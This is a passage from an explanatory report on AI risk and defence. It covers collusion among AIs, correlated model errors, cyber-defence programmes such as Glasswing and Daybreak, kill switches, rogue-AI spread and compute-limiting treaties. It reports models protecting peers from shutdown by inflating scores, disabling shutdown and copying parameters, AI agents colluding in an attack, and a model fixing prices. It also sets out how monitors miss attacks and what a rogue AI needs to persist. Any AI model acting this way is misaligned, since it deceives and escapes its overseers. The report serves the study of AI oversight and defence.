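A majority can contain an attack only if it has time to intervene or can repair the damage afterwards. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies that allow neither. For example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited ability to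 prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it also harmed them.

Suppose 10,000 groups have an AI that could design a weapon of this kind, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of using it. The chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

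in the first year, and about 63 per cent over ten years. On average, only one group in 100,000 attacks in a given year, so almost every AI is in safe hands, but this doesn't help unless the others can stop the attacker. How much a defender has to spend to do so differs greatly between weapons.

Turchin and colleagues raise the same objection to their own proposal. A rogue AI could act locally and quickly kill everybody with a weapon such as a very large cobalt bomb or a biological virus. They reply that a large net could probably monitor its members closely enough to prevent such an act or contain its results. The net would need surveillance as thorough as an AI Nanny's, and the power to act on it. Its advantage is that many parties would share this power, so one faulty or corrupt AI could not use it alone. Sharing the power would still give people little protection against the surveillance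 itself.

### Whether AIs would collude

A balance also fails if the AIs that should watch one another collude against people. Drexler argues that project managers can make collusion difficult, and lists conditions that affect it.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few AIs have to take part | many AIs have to take part |
| it works even if some refuse | one refusal ruins it |
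| the AIs have similar histories and aims | the AIs have different histories and opposing aims |
| any AI can communicate with any other | information flows only through a few fixed channels |
| they deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |

Suppose 20 AIs have to keep a plot secret, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the probability is 90 per cent, however many copies there are.

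In the attack on Hugging Face, the large number of agents gave little protection because the other conditions all favoured collusion. Hundreds of agents took part, and most ran on the same model, had similar tasks and could communicate freely. Hundreds more on their message board did not join in, but the attackers didn't need them. The agents were trying to pass their tests, so the case is not evidence of a general loyalty among AIs.

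In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would protect one another from shutdown. They gave seven models office tasks, such as assessing another model's work, that would lead to that model being shut down. Nobody told the models to protect it, but their files described past dealings with it. Some inflated its scores, changed settings to prevent the shutdown or copied its parameters to another computer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown process about 15 per cent of the time when the other model had been uncooperative, and almost always when it had been cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes objected openly that the shutdown was unethical.

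These models are several generations old, and the researchers built the scenarios to bring out such behaviour. The files may have prompted the models to continue a story about colleagues, and a model might protect useful software without feeling solidarity. Why the models behaved this way matters more for predicting how AIs would behave in untested situations than it does to someone who relies on one AI to report on another, since the report is false whatever the reason.

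AIs can also collude for profit. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a simulation in which models ran competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as possible, arranged with its competitors to fix prices. Andon Labs noted signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so it may have treated the arrangement as a move in a game. The case still shows that opposing interests don't guarantee honest competition when rivals can talk and all of them gain from an agreement.

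### Shared errors

AIs that never communicate can still fail together if they make the same mistakes. Suppose five AIs check a plan, and each misses a serious fault 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If half of each checker's misses come from a weakness they all share, all five miss it about 5 per cent of the time. Adding more checkers with the same weakness would not bring this below 5 per cent.

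Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes. More accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A group of the best available AIs checking one another may therefore be less diverse than one would expect from the number of companies that built them.

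*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Such a judge could approve a fault because it has the same one, even with no plan to deceive anyone. Companies that train new models on the output of related ones could also spread a fault through much of a group of AIs meant to check one another without noticing, as the experiment with the owl-loving teacher suggests.

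Projects can reduce the risk that all their checkers miss the same fault by using checkers from different developers, with different training data and methods, and by adding checks that don't rely on language models, such as mathematical proofs or physical measurements. They can also plant known faults and count how often every checker misses the same one. That count is a better guide to this risk than each checker's separate score, though it covers only the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

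## Defending against hostile AIs that already exist

If a hostile AI gets past its owners and any other AIs that watch it, people still have to withstand what it does. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a great advantage of a defence that could stop even a superintelligence is that it would work against an AI with bad goals, a criminal or hostile state with an obedient AI, and a company that used its AI to seize power. It would also make open-weight models far less dangerous.

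In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend something similar as national policy. They argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

Defence has three steps: making targets harder to attack, detecting the attacks that get through, and then responding and recovering. Strength in one step can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a hospital with good backups can survive a break-in it failed to prevent, though backups don't help against an attack that kills everyone at once.

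In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater respond to doubts that any defence could hold against a superintelligence by arguing that it would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, it could not try all 2^256 possible values of a modern encryption key. But it wouldn't need to if the software that uses the key had a mistake in it. Physical limits therefore protect people only if they can find and fix most of their mistakes first.

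### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. It varies with the target and the kind of attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when both sides invest more. If AI makes both sides better at what they already do, it has much the same effect as extra investment.

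One of their examples is the search for unknown flaws in software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the two search independently, the defender has found any particular flaw with probability *D*/*N*, so the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

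usable flaws. Neither *A* nor *D* can be more than *N*. The table gives the result for a program with ten flaws.

| Defender's effort | Attacker makes half the effort | Attacker makes the same effort | Attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. Once both have searched a lot, the defender has found nearly all the flaws and the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. An attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as valuable as a wall along half of it.

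The defender's costs follow the same pattern. To hold the attacker to one usable flaw on average, the defender has to make an effort of

*D* = *N*(1 − 1/*A*).

With ten flaws, the defender has to spend 5 against an attacker who spends 2, which is two and a half times as much. Against an attacker who spends 10, the defender has to spend only 9, slightly less than the attacker.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that allowing for related discoveries favoured the defender but did not change the basic pattern. If both sides use similar AI tools, the attacker will find fewer flaws that the defender doesn't already know about.

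A more serious problem is that, in the model, every flaw the defender finds is repaired. Suppose instead that the defender repairs only a share *r* of them in time. If both sides make the same effort *x*, the attacker can expect *x*(1 − *rx*/*N*) usable flaws. When *r* is a half or less, this number rises with effort until both sides have found every flaw. With ten flaws and *r* = 0.5, the attacker ends up with five usable flaws, compared with none if the defender repaired them all. Better tools for finding flaws can therefore make software less safe if repairs do not keep up.

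### Early access for defenders

A developer can give its strongest models to the people who maintain critical software before comparable models spread, so that defenders can search for flaws first. Anthropic began doing this on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, to about 50 organisations and withheld it from the public. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely.

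Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but they agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75.

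Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had been repaired. Most reports were recent, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and the new reports added to the work of already overloaded maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses that scanned their own code did better, repairing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. They could change the code themselves, without first persuading an outside maintainer that the flaw was real.

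By October the totals were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations and that just over 9,300 patches had been made, about one for every 14 flaws.

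### Outside criticism of Glasswing

These figures come mainly from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders have found problems with them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws when its detailed ledger listed 202. He still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

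VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) updates the count to November, when Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings from its own work and its ledger marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's free scanning service.

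Many of the 37,966 findings are probably false, trivial or duplicates, so maintainers have repaired a larger share of the real and serious flaws than of the findings as a whole. VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. Defenders may have repaired the others in time, or perhaps attackers would never have bothered with most of them.

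In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained in June that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, attackers with ordinary models may already be able to find many of the same flaws, and the defenders' head start is shorter than Anthropic thinks.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

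OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, gives access to more people. CyberScoop quotes the company's view that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI still checks who its users are, because the same abilities help attackers. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Daybreak Red offers specialised models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for riskier research that general models often refuse.

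Most organisations do not have experts who could use such a model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (10 August 2026) explained that the company would therefore also work through the security firms that already protect these organisations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* counted 16 such partners. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and wanted defenders to use it within six months.

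Daybreak also tries to deal with the shortage of repairs. ITPro, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits founded Patch the Planet to help open-source projects fix the flaws found in their code. More than 30 projects had joined by June, including curl and the Python programming language. The number of serious flaws repaired and the time the repairs took would be better measures of protection than the money and the number of partners, which measure OpenAI's effort.

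Early access also carries risks, because each additional user might misuse the model or let somebody steal it. Anthropic now divides access into three levels and works with the US government to vet members of the least restricted one. This limits the number of people who can use the most dangerous abilities, but organisations that the company or the government distrusts may have to defend themselves with weaker models.

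### How long the head start lasts

Defenders have a head start until attackers get a comparable model. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long that takes, since attackers can use them freely. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

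Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast people repair flaws. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share they have repaired after *t* months is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Time to repair half of the remaining flaws | Repaired after 4 months | Repaired after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 91% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% |
| 12 months | 21% | 33% |

With a four-month head start, defenders who take six months to repair half of their flaws leave 63 per cent unrepaired, while those who take two months leave 25 per cent. The slower defenders would need a year's head start to match that. Speeding up repairs may be easier than holding back every comparable model for another eight months.

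The figures from October suggest a much slower rate than any in the table. If one patch repairs one flaw, and people have repaired about 7 per cent of the flaws after four to six months, they would need three to five years to repair half. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the count of patches may be incomplete and sensible owners repair the most dangerous flaws first. But a patch protects only the people who install it, which makes actual protection slower.

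The head start is also getting shorter for individual flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that, for flaws reported to maintainers from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90. Anthropic says that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping it secret achieves less. If attackers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw each month, they have a 27 per cent chance of finding it within three months. If the monthly chance is 50 per cent, the three-month chance rises to 88 per cent.

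A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to act, but publication tells attackers about any flaw that is still unpatched. Anthropic will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. It will continue to suggest a patch where it can.

Defenders can protect themselves without waiting for every patch. Anthropic recommends using safer default settings and requiring more than a password to log in, because these measures make many flaws harder to exploit, including flaws that nobody has found yet.

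### Noticing an attack

Some attacks will succeed despite defences, and many victims do not notice. The Indian organisations that AI models broke into during tests learned of the break-ins only from the AI companies.

Defenders often get too many alerts. Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, and ten of them belong to an attack. Even a detector that flags 99 per cent of the attacker's events and only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about ten true ones, so only about one alert in 100 would be real. Staff who have to read them all will probably start to ignore them.

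AI can help by checking alerts and collecting the evidence for each. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* gives examples from security firms. Darktrace uses OpenAI's models to add information about the business to each incident, so staff can see which matter most. Cloudflare combines the models with internet traffic data to identify the flaws that most urgently need repair.

Defenders also have to find out who or what is attacking. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because the right international response depended on it. If the officials mistook a rogue AI for a hostile state, they might retaliate against a government that was itself under attack. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand how to share evidence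 during an attack.

### Responding and recovering

A victim can disconnect the affected machines, cancel stolen passwords and keys, and rebuild its systems from clean copies. Hugging Face did much of this in July. To recover from a larger attack, hospitals, banks and power companies need backups that an attacker cannot reach over the network, and staff who have practised working without their computers.

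The company that runs the attacking AI can do more, if it knows what is happening. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted after the July attack. When a monitor raises an alert about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, so the agent is also stopped if nobody can work out what it is doing. This is an improvement on June, when staff decided that a test could continue after an alert.

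Automatic shutdown does nothing about attacks that the monitor misses. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten trials and 20 in none. Automatic shutdown would therefore have failed every time against half of the attacks, however quickly it worked.

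Another approach is to cut off the credentials or chips an agent needs. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, and claims it works even if the agent tries to evade it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licences for the chips an AI runs on could then stop it, but only if every advanced chip it could reach required a licence and the AI could not get around the requirement.

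### What a rogue AI needs in order to persist

A rogue AI is much harder to stop if it has spread beyond its maker's computers. To spread, it needs other computers powerful enough to run it, and either money to rent them or a way to use them without the owners noticing. It then has to make new copies faster than defenders remove them. To coordinate, the copies have to communicate, which gives defenders another chance to detect them. In the long run, it needs somebody to supply electricity and replace broken hardware.

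Models have shown some of the necessary abilities separately. In the experiments by Potter and colleagues, some models copied another model's parameters to a different computer. Persisting is much harder, because a copy can't do anything without a machine to run it, and a large model needs expensive hardware.

Whether a rogue AI spreads or dies out depends mainly on one number. Let *R* be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before defenders shut it down. If the AI starts with 100 copies, the number after *n* rounds of copying is

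100 × *R*^*n*.

At *R* = 1.2 there are about 620 copies after ten rounds, and at *R* = 0.8 there are about 11. Defenders can therefore shrink the number of copies without finding them all at once, by slowing copying or speeding up detection enough to bring *R* below 1. Cloud companies could do much of this by checking who rents large amounts of computing power. But a single missed copy could start spreading again when defenders relax.

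### Responses to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) studied what the United States could do against an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He cited scenarios, including a 2024 analysis by METR, in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies. He considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might take quickly and alone, and found serious problems with all three he examined.

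The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics the AI runs on. Nobody knows how well this would work, since ordinary buildings offer some shielding and data centres may offer more. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions, which could destroy power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back.

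Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. The internet has redundant connections across many countries, so the United States would struggle to shut it down alone, and a capable AI might find routes that remained. A shutdown would contain the AI at best. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise this without the internet.

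Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AIs against the rogue one. Some would compete with it for computing power, and others would hunt down its copies and delete them. He considers this relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. The hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it managed to get. But the restrictions that kept them under human control might also make them too weak to win, and without restrictions they could go rogue themselves. The builders of an AI Nanny would face the same dilemma.

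An invented example shows why the chance of success matters so much. Suppose a shutdown costs 100 and a successful rogue AI would cost 1,000. If *p* is the probability that the AI really is catastrophic, and *e* is the probability that the shutdown would then stop it, the shutdown is worthwhile only if

*p* × *e* × 1,000 > 100.

If the shutdown is 80 per cent likely to work, officials should order it once *p* is above 12.5 per cent. If it is only 20 per cent likely to work, they should wait until *p* is above 50 per cent, and by then the AI may have spread further.

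Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so preventing such a crisis is extremely important. He also recommends that governments and companies plan together beforehand, because many local measures may do more good and less damage than a single global one. For example, an operator who knows where a rogue AI is running can cut the power to that data centre.

### Biological threats

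Much of this also applies if an AI, or somebody using one, causes an epidemic. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders and customers, which makes dangerous material harder to get. Regularly testing wastewater and patients can reveal an outbreak early. Hospitals can prepare by stockpiling protective equipment and practising for an emergency. AI developers could also give designers of vaccines and diagnostic tests early access to new models, as they do for software maintainers.

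Repair is the main exception. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day and restore damaged ones from backups, but nobody can do the same for human bodies. Vaccines take time to develop, test and distribute, and each usually protects against one disease or a few related ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result for software does not show that defenders would win if both sides invested more in biology.

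Clean indoor air and good masks work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen before. The arithmetic is the same as for copies of a rogue AI. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, preventing 60 per cent of infections leaves *R* at 1.2 and the epidemic keeps growing, while preventing 70 per cent reduces *R* to 0.9 and it shrinks. These measures also work from the first day, which matters a great deal because an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 20,000-fold in the 100 days that even a very fast vaccine programme might take.

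## Rules that bind every AI project

Nobody can patch human bodies after an attack, and a rogue AI that has spread may be impossible to remove. Stopping dangerous AIs before anyone builds them is therefore safer, and governments could try to do this with rules for every project. If each project has to guard against its own errors, all the others gain some external safety.

A rule that binds every AI project has to concern something outsiders can observe. Somebody has to check that projects obey it, and a breach has to have consequences.

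### Choosing something observable

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which AI will be dangerous, so instead of a ban on dangerous AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes checking that nobody uses AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude hardware that could not support such a run, such as a personal computer, and then check the rest.

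Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few companies can make.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define verification as checking whether a claim is true. A country might claim, for example, that a data centre only runs old models. But a country that breaks the rules may make no claim at all about the chips it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore divide the work into three tasks:

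- stop anyone from misusing chips in monitored data centres;
- make sure that all new chips go to monitored data centres;
- find existing chips that their owners have hidden.

They sorted the measures in eight proposals by task and found that most attention had gone to the first task. They think the measures for the third will fail soonest as training becomes cheaper.

### A draft treaty

Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published one of the most detailed proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Many of its provisions come from arms control, as do many in an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*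 (2023).

The treaty treats training runs according to their size:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

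The ban would cover new models of a size that companies already sell. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities. An undeclared group could have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

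Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting the chips run finished models. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine. Chips that reliably report their own use would need fewer inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

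New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production. A secret factory for frontier AI chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

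The United States and China would head the treaty's council. Both would have to agree on its decisions, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch, which was looking only for large sites, had identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips.

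The danger from a hidden site depends on how quickly it can complete a training run. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 useful operations per second under the fairly optimistic assumptions in the draft treaty, so *N* of them complete a run of *C* FLOP in

*t* = *C* / (*N* × 10^15) seconds.

The table combines this formula with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on how visible a site would be.

| Size of site, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | How visible the site is |
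|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Usually visible to satellites, unless somebody disguises it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Difficult to hide, even deliberately |

A site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the treaty's limit in under two weeks, and satellites would probably not find it. But the limit leaves a safety margin, and a model of that size would be weaker than many already in use. A training run a hundred times larger would need a site much harder to hide.

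The evidence on finding data centres by satellite comes from only one public study, in which a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

Investigators can combine satellites with sales records, informants and other methods. Suppose four independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site within a year. Together they have a chance of

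1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76 per cent.

But at the same rate, the chance of finding the site during a 12-day training run is only about 5 per cent. Investigators therefore have to find it while its owners are collecting chips and building it, which takes much longer than the run.

A higher limit on training compute is easier to enforce. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed the highest limit, but that limit would also permit far more capable models.

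### Cheaper training

Even a well-enforced limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After *y* years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take

10^24 / 3^*y*.

After three years, the training would take about 3.7 × 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could complete in 27 days instead of two years. The owner would not have to declare the chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of about seven.

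Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty must also restrict research on better training methods for general AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training over many small sites. They admit such restrictions are normally a bad idea. To enforce them, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and protect whistleblowers. This may be possible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

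Watching researchers is also less useful when AIs do part of the research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not obviously contribute much to creating superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. A treaty signed now would probably need rules for what people may do with finished models as well as for training new ones.

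### Stolen and published models

Limits on training don't affect stolen or open-weight models that people already have, and removing a model's safeguards may take far less than 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could look for dangerous uses in monitored data centres, but this is harder than checking whether somebody is training a new model, and nobody knows how well it would work.

Scher and colleagues wanted governments to halt AI development before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. In cybersecurity, such a model may already exist, since OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. A treaty would therefore need to make developers protect their models from theft and restrict the publication of the most dangerous ones.

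### What follows a breach

Under the draft treaty, enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt the project by other means. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. Members could buy chips if they accepted monitoring.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence. They also recognise that leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon an AI treaty and race to build superintelligence first.

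The treaty would be hardest to enforce against its two leading members, the United States and China. No court or police force could compel either to stop, so each country's compliance would depend on the other's power to retaliate. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two would check each other's domestic enforcement and what response to a breach would deter another.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

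Some strategists think that the power to retaliate could restrain countries even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument goes as follows:

1. A country with far better AI than its rivals might dominate them, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
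2. Its rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop it.
3. They can do so fairly easily, with anything from secret cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.
4. The country expects this, so it does not try to gain such an advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They also propose measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom the threat of sabotage may not deter, and to make their own country more competitive.

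Barnett and Scher (2025) agree in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the world may end up in this arrangement by default. They describe an escalation from cyberattacks, to secretly corrupting a rival's model, to destroying data centres or chip factories. The threat of these attacks alone might be enough to make countries restrain their own companies.

An invented example shows how much the third step matters. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a country, a sabotaged bid costs it 50, and not trying is worth 0. If the chance of sabotage is *s*, the bid is worth

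100(1 − *s*) − 50*s* = 100 − 150*s*.

The threat deters the country only if *s*, the chance that rivals notice the project in time and stop it, is above two thirds. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of noticing in time and an 80 per cent chance of then stopping the project, *s* is 64 per cent, and the country still gains slightly by trying.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a common objection to deterrence. Everyone can see a nuclear attack, but it is much harder to see how close a rival is to superintelligence, because an important advance may be an idea instead of a building. A country could also misread ordinary research, strike, and start a war over a threat that didn't exist.

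Deterrence also fails if a country thinks its rival will go ahead anyway. In the example, suppose that a country that holds back will lose to its rival, for a payoff of −100. If it tries, the worst outcome is sabotage, for a payoff of −50, so it should try however likely sabotage is. A country's threat to stop its rivals therefore works better if it also makes a believable promise to hold back.

Each country also has to remain vulnerable. Barnett and Scher cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. The equivalent for AI would be leaving data centres open to attack, which is risky because criminals and rogue AIs may attack them too.

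A treaty could remove some of these difficulties. Inspections would show countries what their rivals were doing, and large declared data centres would be easier to disable if a government broke the treaty. Without inspections, the threat of sabotage offers some protection against a rival state's large, visible project, but little against a hidden one and none against an accident that happens before anybody notices the danger.

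### Laws on developers

Existing laws require much less of developers than the draft treaty would. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

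The EU AI Act mainly guards against developers' own errors. It also gives Europeans some protection from other people's AIs, because it applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU and its security requirement makes models harder to steal. But its duties depend largely on a company placing a model on the market, so it may not reach unreleased models like the main one in the attack on Hugging Face.

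New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These rules again mostly protect against a developer's own errors, though prompt reports could also help potential victims. But a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so the deadline would not have produced an earlier warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

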